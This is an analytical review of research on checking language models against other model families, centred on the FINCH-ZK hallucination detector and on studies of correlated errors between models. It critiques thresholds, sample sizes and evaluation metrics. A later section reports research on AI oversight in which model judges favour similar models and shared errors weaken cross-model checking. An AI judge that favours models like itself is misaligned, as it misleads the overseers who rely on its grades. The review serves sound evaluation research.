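One steering study, *REFLEX* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2025), lists "cross-model transfer" among its findings, but its table of results describes transfer between datasets. The study used steering to improve automatic fact-checking, in which a model labels a claim as true, false or something in between and explains why. The researchers compared a base model with its fine-tuned version and extracted steering directions from cases where only one of the two gave the right verdict.

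The table is a better guide than the text to what Kong and colleagues tested. They extracted directions from Llama 2 on one set of claims and used them in Llama 2 on another set, then did the same with Qwen 3. The source and target were separately fine-tuned versions of the same base model, which may be what the text means by "cross-model". Kong and colleagues did not transfer any directions between Llama and Qwen.

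Even this easier kind of transfer was unreliable. The researchers scored verdicts by macro-F1, which is out of 100 and gives each label equal weight. In Llama 2, directions from the RAW-FC dataset raised the score on another dataset, LIAR-RAW, by 7.54 points. But in Qwen 3, directions from LIAR-RAW lowered the score on RAW-FC by 17.31 points.

Kong and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the source model, since directions from models with higher scores transferred better. But the table contains only four transfers, and in both families the version trained on RAW-FC had the higher score, so the datasets could explain the result instead. Lee and colleagues found that directions from different datasets had little in common even within one model, which makes a loss like Qwen's less surprising. A developer moving a steering direction between families would face this problem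 and would also have to align the two models' activations.

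## What did the Claude and Llama experiment with cross-family checking show?

Claude's customers can't probe or steer it, but they can compare its answers with those of other families. The most direct published test of this on both Claude and Llama is *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025), from Amazon Web Services. It describes FINCH-ZK, a system that checks an answer against other models' answers and then rewrites it. On 198 difficult science questions, FINCH-ZK raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 71.7% to 75.8% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 68.2% to 76.8%. Goel, Schwartz and Qi cite these gains as evidence of a "model-agnostic design". However, Claude's gain is small enough that it could be due to chance, and it is unclear how much of Llama's gain came from using other families.

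### How FINCH-ZK checks and rewrites an answer

"Zero-knowledge" in the paper's title means that the system looks nothing up and that its only evidence is other models' answers to the same question.

FINCH-ZK begins with seven versions of the question, because a model may repeat the same mistake when the wording stays the same. One is the original, one adds "Let's think step by step", and one asks for at least 1,000 words. Claude 3 Sonnet writes the other four, which rephrase the question, add three sentences before it, add three sentences after it, or split it into smaller questions.

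Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 then produce ten sample answers in total. A program shuffles the models and the question versions and cycles through both lists, so two of the models supply three answers each and the other two supply two each. These four models are the samplers whichever model is the target. When Claude 4 Sonnet is the target, four to six of the ten samples come from Claude models, including two or three from Claude 4 Sonnet itself. When Llama is the target, seven or eight come from other families.

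Next, a program splits the target's answer into sentences. A judge, by default the small and fast Claude 3 Haiku, compares every sentence with every sample and decides whether the sample supports the sentence, contradicts it or doesn't contain enough information to tell. With 10 samples, an answer of 11 sentences needs 110 judgments.

The improver, by default the same model as the target, corrects the answer in two passes. It first rewrites each flagged sentence, using a summary of the objections and the judge's explanations. It then rewrites the whole answer, given the original question, the corrected answer and the samples.

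The paper illustrates this with a short biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. The first draft says that Lamport received a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley. The judge flags only that sentence out of 11, and the improver correctly changes the university to Brandeis. The second pass then replaces the entire text and adds more than ten details, including Lamport's birthday, the LaTeX typesetting system and three more awards. The system's note on the changes lists the Byzantine Generals' Problem as an omission in the first draft, but the new version omits it too. Goel and colleagues present FINCH-ZK as correcting only the faulty parts of an answer, which fits the first pass but not the second.

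### Two dissenting answers out of ten are enough

To decide which sentences to rewrite, FINCH-ZK gives each judgment a value of 0 for agreement, 0.5 for neutral and 1 for contradiction. It then takes a weighted average, in which a contradiction has weight 4, an agreement 2 and a neutral judgment 1:

score = Σ (weight × value) ÷ Σ weight

With c contradictions, a agreements and n neutral judgments, this becomes

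score = (4c + 0.5n) ÷ (4c + 2a + n)

A sentence counts as accurate if it scores 0.33 or lower, contradicted if it scores 0.67 or higher, and neutral if it scores in between. The improver rewrites both neutral and contradicted sentences.

| Contradict | Neutral | Agree | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 ÷ 22 = 0.18 | Accurate, left alone |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 ÷ 24 = 0.333 | Neutral, rewritten |
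| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50 | Neutral, rewritten |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 ÷ 30 = 0.667 | Neutral, rewritten |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 24 ÷ 32 = 0.75 | Contradicted, rewritten |

Two contradictions only narrowly outweigh eight agreements, and the sentence would pass if the threshold were exactly one third instead of 0.33. Since each sampler model supplies at least two answers, a single dissenting model can trigger a rewrite even when the other three support the sentence. That helps if only the dissenting model has the fact right, but if it is the only one that has the fact wrong, the improver receives a correct sentence with instructions to fix it. The improver might still leave the sentence unchanged, because its instructions include looking for recurring conflicts.

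A true but obscure detail can also trigger a rewrite. If none of the ten samples mentions it, its score is 0.5, even though no model has contradicted it.

The number of contradicting samples needed to trigger a rewrite depends on how many samples are drawn. When all the other samples agree with the sentence, it takes four contradictions out of 20, two out of ten, and only one out of five or three. Drawing fewer samples saves money but makes the system more likely to rewrite a good sentence because of one bad sample.

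Goel and colleagues chose the threshold because it balanced missed errors against false alarms on their two test datasets. They don't report scores on questions that weren't used to choose the threshold, so the results may be slightly too favorable.

### Finding errors in old ChatGPT answers

Goel and colleagues tested detection on *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 847 answers that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, covering world knowledge, science, mathematics, reasoning, and writing and recommendations. Chen and colleagues divided the answers into 4,425 segments, mostly single sentences. They couldn't get reliable labels from crowd workers, so six expert annotators labelled the segments, searching for evidence themselves. Two annotators agreed on 91.3% of segments. A third of the answers contained at least one error, and the share ranged from 22.6% in reasoning to 46.2% in world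 knowledge.

Goel and colleagues report precision (the share of flagged answers that really contain an error), recall (the share of faulty answers that the system flags) and F1, which combines the two as a harmonic mean. FINCH-ZK flags an answer as non-factual if at least one of its sentences counts as contradicted. The published percentages work out at these numbers of answers:

| Detector | Faulty answers found, of 282 | False alarms, of 565 | F1 |
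|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 111 | 67 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4 with reference sources | 144 | 80 | 56.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 151 | 54 | 62.0 |
| FINCH-ZK, all samples from Claude 4 Sonnet | 146 | 43 | 62.0 |
| FINCH-ZK, four sampler models | 150 | 29 | 65.1 |
| FINCH-ZK, four sampler models, Llama 4 Scout as judge | 227 | 86 | 76.3 |

Using four sampler models instead of one reduced false alarms from 43 to 29 but found only four more faulty answers. One model can make an odd mistake and repeat it in most of its samples, which makes a correct sentence look wrong. With four models, the others are likely to outvote it.

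The paper's abstract gives a 6–39% improvement in F1. The 6% figure seems to come from subtracting one percentage gain over GPT-4 from another. Compared directly, FINCH-ZK's F1 is about 5% higher than SelfCheckGPT's, both for whole answers and for single sentences.

Changing the judge mattered more than changing the samplers. Replacing Claude 3 Haiku with Llama 4 Scout as the judge raised F1 by 11 points. Scout found 77 more faulty answers but also raised 57 more false alarms. Keeping Haiku but having it judge all of an answer's sentences together also raised F1, to 71.7. Adding more sampler models slightly lowered F1 for whole answers, and doubling the samples to 20 made almost no difference, so a developer with a limited budget would do better to spend it on the judge. The gain from Scout doesn't show that a judge should come from another family, because Scout is also a newer model than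 Haiku. Claude 4 Sonnet, judging all the sentences together, reached an F1 of 74.3.

These results also don't show that another family checks a model's answers better than the model itself does. ChatGPT wrote all the answers, so even the version with only Claude samples was a cross-family check. So was SelfCheckGPT, which here took its samples from Claude 4 Sonnet instead of ChatGPT. The experiment therefore compares using one outside model with using four. All of them are much newer than the 2023 ChatGPT, so they can catch its mistakes more easily than a current model's.

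### Eight more right answers for Claude, 17 for Llama

Goel and colleagues tested mitigation on GPQA-diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators kept only questions on which experts agreed and most people from other fields failed. Goel and colleagues report that experts in the relevant subject score 81.3%. Skilled outsiders score 22.1%, slightly worse than guessing among four options, even with unrestricted web access and typically half an hour per question.

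The table gives the number of correct answers. In the baseline, the model reasons step by step and answers once. Self-consistency voting uses ten samples, and the cross-model version draws them from the four models in FINCH-ZK's pool. For this test, SelfCheckGPT also had a correction stage.

| Method | Claude 4 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 142 (71.7%) | 135 (68.2%) |
| Self-consistency | 145 (73.2%) | 134 (67.7%) |
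| Cross-model vote | 141 (71.2%) | 146 (73.7%) |
| SelfCheckGPT with correction | 141 (71.2%) | 150 (75.8%) |
| FINCH-ZK | 150 (75.8%) | 152 (76.8%) |

FINCH-ZK came first for both models. It removed 14% of Claude's errors and 27% of Llama's, at around 40 times the cost of a single answer from Claude.

Whether Claude's net gain of eight questions is more than luck depends on how many answers changed. In an exact McNemar's test, the p-value is 0.039 if FINCH-ZK fixed ten answers and broke two, but 0.057 if it fixed 11 and broke three. The gain therefore passes the usual 5% test only if at most 12 answers switched between right and wrong. Goel and colleagues don't report that number. It could easily be higher, since 12 is only 6% of the questions and the system rewrites whole answers after showing the improver ten others.

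The statistical evidence for Llama's gain is much stronger. A net gain of 17 would pass the same test even if about 65 answers, a third of the questions, had changed.

The experiment is too small to show that FINCH-ZK works better on Llama than on Claude. The two gains differ by nine questions, or 4.5 percentage points. Even in the most favorable case, where the system made no correct answers wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would include zero, running from about −0.2 to +9.3 points if the changes on the two models were unrelated. The interval would be wider if the system also made some correct answers wrong, and narrower if the changes overlapped.

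The same four models supplied the votes for both targets, so the final scores from the cross-model vote should be almost equal. They differ by five questions, which gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance. The vote appears to help Llama and slightly harm Claude mainly because Llama's baseline was lower.

### Did the other families make the difference?

Goel and colleagues changed one part of FINCH-ZK at a time to see which parts mattered for mitigation, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the only target.

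| Version of FINCH-ZK | Correct answers, of 198 | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ten samples from four models | 150 | +8 |
| All samples from Claude 4 Sonnet | 142 | 0 |
| Three samples | 138 | −4 |
| Five samples | 141 | −1 |
| Twenty samples | 156 | +14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Scout added to the pool | 144 | +2 |
| Claude 4 Opus added to the pool | 150 | +8 |
| No sentence-level correction | 144 | +2 |
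| Llama 4 Maverick as improver | 148 | +6 |

The second row is the study's best evidence that cross-family checking helps. When Claude 4 Sonnet supplied all the samples, its gain disappeared, even though the question versions, the judge and both rewriting passes were the same. Confident errors, which a model repeats from sample to sample, would explain this.

However, removing the other models also removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the difference could partly come from having several models rather than several families. The difference also rests on the same eight questions whose significance is in doubt. A clearer test would leave out one family at a time for both targets.

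Using fewer samples to save money may not work, because Claude scored slightly below its baseline with both three and five samples. The scoring rule is a likely explanation. With so few samples, a single dissenting answer can send a correct sentence for rewriting. With 20 samples, four have to dissent, and Claude gained 14 questions. Adding weaker samplers made the pool more diverse but did not help, which fits the same explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Scout scored 59.3% and 47.0% in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* tests, well below the target, so they would often have contradicted correct answers.

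Pool quality also matters for the comparison between Claude and Llama. Both targets share one pool, so a weaker target can gain more from it, and Llama may have improved more because its helpers were stronger. Its baseline was seven questions lower than Claude's. But independent scores suggest the two targets were about equally good at these questions. Vals AI measured 69.44% for both Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking. Llama also received more samples from outside its own family, so the number of outside samples may have mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote them.

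Llama's result is even harder to interpret because it is unclear which model generated SelfCheckGPT's samples when Llama was the target. With correction added, SelfCheckGPT gained 15 questions for Llama, two fewer than FINCH-ZK. According to the paper's appendix, Claude 4 Sonnet generated the samples for both SelfCheckGPT and self-consistency. If Claude also generated them for Llama, then Llama gained almost as much from Claude alone as from the whole pool.

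The self-consistency scores suggest instead that Llama supplied its own samples, at least for that method. A vote among Claude's samples should give about the same result for either target, but the scores were 145 for Claude and 134 for Llama, and Llama's is almost identical to its own baseline. If Llama also supplied its own samples for SelfCheckGPT, then it gained 15 questions without help from another family, and cross-family sampling added two. The published results fit both readings, which lead to opposite conclusions about how much Llama needs other families.

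FINCH-ZK also helped when Claude used extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before answering. Claude 4 Sonnet got 143 questions right with thinking alone and 159 (80.3%) after FINCH-ZK checked and rewrote those answers. This gain of 16 is twice the gain without thinking and would remain statistically significant even if more than 50 answers had changed, so it is stronger evidence than the headline result that FINCH-ZK helps Claude. However, the study's 72.2% baseline may have been low, since Vals AI measured 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking. Against that higher figure, the gain would be about ten questions.

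### Full marks for responses with the wrong answer

Choosing the right option doesn't guarantee that the explanation is sound, so Goel and colleagues also scored complete responses. They used a model that compares each response with the dataset's reference explanation, and separately used FINCH-ZK's own detector.

| Target | Improver | Correct option | Passed against reference explanation | Passed FINCH-ZK's detector |
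|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None (baseline) | 71.7% | 50.0% | 69.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.8% | 59.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None (baseline) | 68.2% | 42.9% | 63.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Maverick | 76.8% | 90.9% | 92.4% |

When Llama rewrote Claude's answers, 179 responses passed the comparison with the reference explanation, but only 148 gave the correct option. At least 31 responses, about 16% of the total, passed with the wrong answer. A response with the wrong answer shouldn't pass a test of factual accuracy, so the 90.4% pass rate isn't a reliable measure of it.

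Goel and colleagues suggest that Llama's rewrites scored higher because a second model family can correct biases that Claude would repeat. But Llama scored just as high when it rewrote its own answers, without a second family. Perhaps Llama's rewrites state less that the judge can object to, or imitate the samples more closely. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations. On the measure that doesn't depend on the judge's preferences, switching the improver from Claude to Llama led to two fewer correct answers.

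FINCH-ZK's own detector is an even weaker basis for evaluating FINCH-ZK. The detector scores text higher when it agrees with other models' answers, and the improver has already revised the text to fit such answers. Scores should therefore rise whether or not the text has become more accurate.

The correct-option scores are therefore the most reliable evidence of mitigation, but they show the smallest gains. The paper argues that the other two scores support them because all three rise together. With extended thinking, however, the number of correct options rose by 16 while the number of responses that passed when checked against the reference explanations fell by two.

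### What readers preferred

Goel and colleagues also tested whether people preferred the revised answers. Claude 4 Sonnet answered 50 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and FINCH-ZK revised each answer using three samples. Three annotators with graduate-level education compared the two versions without knowing which was which, and could look things up. They preferred the revised version for 42 of the 50 questions.

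Such a clear majority can't be luck, but it may not reflect a reduction in hallucination. The revised answers were about 50% longer than the originals, averaging 229 tokens compared with 153. The annotators praised the revisions for covering more relevant facts and adding context as well as for correcting mistakes. In the eight cases where they preferred the original, the question was usually simple and didn't need the extra detail. The study doesn't report how many false statements each version contained.

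A longer answer from Claude alone would have been a useful control. If annotators had preferred it almost as often, most of the 84% would reflect length and detail. FINCH-ZK used three samples here, and a similar setup lowered the number of correct options on GPQA-diamond, so readers may like a revision that is no more accurate. The human study did not include Llama's answers.

### The models left out of the paper

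The published mitigation tests cover two target models, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Goel and colleagues say they also tested models from other providers but left those results out because of licensing restrictions and because the findings were similar. Readers can't check how similar they were, or whether any model got worse. The system would look model-agnostic in the published table even if it helped only these two models.

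Within those limits, the study gives some evidence that the method works across models, because the same procedure with the same settings improved both Claude and Llama. It doesn't test direct transfer, since Goel and colleagues didn't tune a version for one model and then apply it to the other. The evidence that samples from other model families help comes from the experiment in which Claude's gain vanished without them, and there is no equivalent experiment for Llama.

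### What newer experiments add

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. Several related studies have tested parts of it and generally found smaller benefits from using a second model family.

*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tested the checker's role separately, using two small models of similar strength, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model checked its own answers and the other's, and the checks were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On one set of questions, Llama scored 0.73 and Qwen 0.71 when checking Llama's answers. When checking Qwen's answers, Qwen scored 0.80 and Llama 0.81. The scores were just as close on a second set, so using a checker from a different family brought no improvement.

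*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the closest test on recent models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude then reviewed them in a fresh session, as did GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best reviewer from another family was not significantly better than Claude reviewing its own work, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better.

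Combining reviews was more useful. One Claude review plus one from another family found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. This resembles FINCH-ZK's result for Claude, where a mixed pool of samples helped but samples from the same model did not. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so a stronger reviewer might have worked as well as one from a different family. Song also measured only whether reviewers found errors, and many of the planted errors were gaps in the code or text rather than false statements.

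*RubricRefine* (2026) found a similar tie in a system that checks and repairs an AI agent's planned use of software tools. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 86.1% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked its plans and in 85.2% when it checked its own. The first figure comes from only three trials, too few to rule out a modest advantage for either checker.

A model that can find an error can't always repair it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models learned that their answer was wrong but not which answer was right. Claude repaired 37.2% of these answers and Llama 16.8%, while choosing another option at random would repair 33.3%. FINCH-ZK's improver has much more information, because it sees the judge's objections and the other models' answers. That may be why Llama did well as an improver in FINCH-ZK but badly in the other study. If so, Llama was mostly taking corrections from the other models'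 answers, and its results would depend heavily on which models supplied them.

FINCH-ZK also assumes that the most stable answer is usually the true one, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) put 48 GPQA questions to Claude Opus 4.7 ten times each. At least eight of the ten answers agreed on 88% of the questions, but the most common answer was right only 58% of the time. Opus 4.7 scored 90.2% on the full GPQA-diamond set in Vals AI's tests, where it could reason at length, so the 58% is not a general measure of its accuracy. Still, a strong recent model can give the same wrong answer consistently on many questions, and comparing the ten samples with each other would have missed most of those errors.

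GPQA-diamond is no longer much use for repeating the experiment. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because scores are close to the maximum, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated". The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 88.9% on its own in Vals AI's tests, while Claude 4 Sonnet reached 80.3% with both extended thinking and FINCH-ZK, so upgrading the model would have raised the score more than adding the checking system.

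Claude Fable 5.1 scores 93.4% on the same tests, with 13 wrong answers. To show a significant gain, FINCH-ZK would have to correct at least six of them without making any of the 185 correct answers wrong. A new test would need questions that current models still often get wrong, such as those in AA-Omniscience. It would also need to let the improver abstain, because a multiple-choice test can't show whether a system detects questions that none of its models can reliably answer or just rewrites guesses to be more persuasive.

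## How often do different families make the same mistake?

A cross-family check such as FINCH-ZK misses any mistake that all its models share. The value of a second family therefore depends on whether it gets the same questions wrong, and whether it gives the same wrong answers.

### What unanimity is worth

Suppose three models each get 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the questions. Exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6%, so a majority vote is wrong on 10.4%.

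Now suppose half of each model's errors are common to all three. All three then fail together on 10% of the questions. On the other 90%, each model errs independently one time in nine, so its total error rate is still 20%.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors common to all |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote is wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| All three models are wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |
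| Split votes in which the majority is wrong | 20% | 11.1% |

When the models share half their errors, the vote gets slightly worse but still beats a single model. Unanimity becomes a much weaker sign of truth, because a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in seven, compared with one in 65 when errors are independent. It is even a little less reliable than a two-to-one vote, since a split rules out the questions on which every model fails. Checking one model against the other two also catches fewer errors. At least one of the two disagrees with 49% of the target's wrong answers, down from 96% with independent errors.

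*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four language models on 3,000 yes-or-no items about the features of writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or 5.7%. If the models' errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong on about 49% of the items to produce that many, which is close to the error rate of random guessing. Some of the 172 could be mistakes in the reference answers.

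Researchers often summarize shared errors as a correlation, which is 0 if two models' errors are independent and 1 if they always fail together. In the worked example with common errors, it is 0.44 for each pair. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a larger group fails together. Three models with the example's error rates and correlations could all be wrong on anywhere from 2.2% to 11.1% of the questions.

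Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. The pairwise correlations between models predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.1% of the problems, but they did so on 5.2%, or 17 problems. A developer who wants to know how often a group of models fails together should count those failures directly.

On yes-or-no questions, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. When more answers are possible, models can be wrong in different ways, and comparing their answers will then show that they disagree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses a mathematical model of voting to separate two causes of shared mistakes: shared difficulty, which makes models fail on the same questions, and a shared attractor, which draws them to the same wrong answer. A consistency check misses an error only when both happen.

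### How often do two wrong models agree?

The largest study of matching wrong answers is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

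When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Nearly every pair exceeded the random rate. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated, though such ratings are partly subjective.

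Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs agreed most on errors. The answer differed between the leaderboards.

| Characteristic of the pair | Added agreement on Helm | Added agreement on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | Not available | 7.6 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

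On Helm, which includes the commercial GPT and Claude models, accuracy mattered about six times as much as sharing a company for how often models made the same mistake. Among the mostly open-weight models on Hugging Face, shared origins mattered more.

Models from different companies can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. A customer who used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing from their agreement.

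Random choice is a low baseline because models choose some wrong options more often than others. If one wrong option accounted for 75% of all wrong answers and the other two for 15% and 10%, two unrelated models would agree 59.5% of the time when both were wrong. This alone could produce Helm's average. The models would then be poor checks on each other, and replacing one with a model from another company wouldn't help, because the new model would tend to choose the same wrong option.

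Models with high agreement on errors can still give different answers to many questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pairs of models disagreed on 16% to 76% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, the test used for the Hugging Face data. Even pairs with similar accuracy disagreed substantially. Much of this disagreement is on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, where a cross-family check can catch the error.

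### When a model repeats a wrong answer 50 times

Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also the source of the evidence on Claude Opus 4.7's consistent mistakes, mainly audits OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course tested the nano, mini and full versions of the model on questions from GPQA-diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. They collected 50 answers per question in each test, 265,000 in total.

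Ding measured self-consistency as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one. More consistent answers were more often right, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 across the models, prompts and tests. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that sorting questions by consistency also sorted them perfectly by correctness.)

On GPQA-diamond, the full model was the most consistent, but its consistency was the least useful signal of whether an answer was correct. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Mini reached the same consistency in 62% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 36% of those. In a separate comparison, asking mini to reason step by step cut the error rate among its highly consistent answers from 39% to 28%.

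For 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested the full model got a consistent wrong answer, even though the students wrote their own prompts, so chance in sampling doesn't explain these errors.

Part of the consistency came from the position of the options. Ding reordered the options in 48 questions and reran mini and the full model. Mini's most common answer had the same content across the original order and two random ones on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the full model. Both models chose D only about 15% or 16% of the time, whichever answer was there. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the margins of error are wide with 48 questions. A model that picks C 50 times may therefore be picking it partly for its position.

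Ding then looked for the same errors in Claude, using ten answers per question from each of three models. The table covers the 46 GPQA questions also used in the GPT-4.1 tests. The expected rate is what would result if each model's wrong answer letters were shuffled between questions, keeping its overall mix of letters the same.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Observed rate | Expected rate |
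|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

Each Claude model chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 about twice as often as expected. The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus (p = 0.07). Both providers' models usually gave these shared wrong answers consistently, so sampling each model again would not have exposed the errors. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions.

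Tempting wrong options could explain the excess, and so could mistakes in the answer key, since Ding found that some questions looked ambiguous or mislabeled. A shared bias toward certain answer letters can't explain it, because the expected rate already accounts for that. The three rows don't independently confirm the excess, because they share the same GPT-4.1 answers and many of the same questions.

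Ding also simulated a system that starts with a cheap GPT-4.1 model and passes a question to a more expensive one when the answers disagree. Its accuracy peaked at 36%, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question gave 40%. The full GPT-4.1 alone reached 33%, so the system was sending its hardest questions to a model that was no better at them. Agreement was more useful for saving money, since stopping once the samples reached a consensus took 60% fewer samples with no rise in errors.

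The audit has several weaknesses. The students didn't record which version of each model they used or when, and they may have shared code. In a later run on 48 questions with a recorded version, full GPT-4.1 was also more consistent than mini but no more accurate. Ding couldn't control Claude's temperature or turn off its internal reasoning, so Claude's scores aren't comparable with GPT-4.1's. The results are weak evidence about current models that reason at length, or about long written answers.

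### Do errors converge as models improve?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, argue that model errors become more alike as models become more capable. (This is a different Goel from the developer of FINCH-ZK.) Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so the researchers built a measure, CAPA, that subtracts this expected agreement:

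CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. The full version of CAPA uses the probability a model assigns to each option, not just its final choice.

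Goel, Strüber and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests. They also found that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves, so convergence would affect grading as well as checking.

Models may also make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose half the questions are hard, and two models get every easy question right but each independently gets half of the hard ones wrong. Each model is then wrong on 25% of all questions. Multiplying those rates predicts that both will be wrong on 6.25%, but both are actually wrong on 12.5%. As models improve, their remaining errors may be concentrated on the hardest questions, which would make them look more alike.

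Goel, Strüber and colleagues considered this and found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reached a less settled conclusion. Its statistical model gives each language model an ability and each answer option a difficulty, so it also allows for tempting wrong options. On the two leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues, this model removed much of the excess agreement, and some correlations changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and the one by Kim and colleagues.

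The adjustment can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlations nearly vanished, because the method treated every mistake those models shared as a sign of a hard question. The correlations returned as the researchers added models from other companies. They conclude that the Helm data are inconclusive. In the Hugging Face data, some similarity remained between models from the same developer or family. The researchers did not directly retest whether similarity rises with accuracy.

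The closest 2026 test of convergence is *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, in which models judged pairs of answers. On the RewardBench dataset, leading commercial models were more accurate than open-weight ones but shared more errors with each other. The average error correlation was 0.42 between commercial models from different providers, compared with 0.07 between a commercial model and an open-weight one. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain this gap, since the weaker models should also fail on questions that are hard for everyone. On a second dataset, the commercial models lost most of their accuracy advantage. GPT, Claude and Grok still shared more errors than the open-weight models did, but a group of Gemini models did not differ much from the open-weight ones.

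These newer results also show that switching families may help little among strong models. Chen's figures below come from testing 15 models on a mix of easier questions and on the harder MMLU-Pro.

| Test | Error correlation within a family | Between families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, RewardBench | 0.40 (Gemini only) | 0.42 |

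Using a different model makes a larger difference than using a different family. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model, but 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. FINCH-ZK's gain on Claude disappeared when Claude 4 Sonnet supplied every sample. Chen's figures suggest that samples from another Claude model might have preserved part of that gain.

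### Predicting shared errors from ordinary writing

If the family name is a poor guide, a developer needs another way to choose a checker. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used models' answers to unrelated prompts to try to predict which models fail together. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including recent GPT and Claude models.

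Their measure relies on file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take less space together than separately. If C is the compressed size, x and y are two responses, and xy is one followed by the other, then

distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If the responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 900 bytes together, they have no patterns in common and the distance is (900 − 400) ÷ 500 = 1. If they compress to 700 bytes together, the distance is 0.6.

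This distance also reflects how often each character appears, so it could mostly reflect formatting habits, such as a preference for bullet points. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled the order of the bytes in every response, measured the distances again, and used regression to remove the part that the scrambled text could predict. They call the remainder "inferred generative-process diversity". They calculate it from finished text alone, without information about how developers trained the models, and it could also change with the prompt or the sampling settings.

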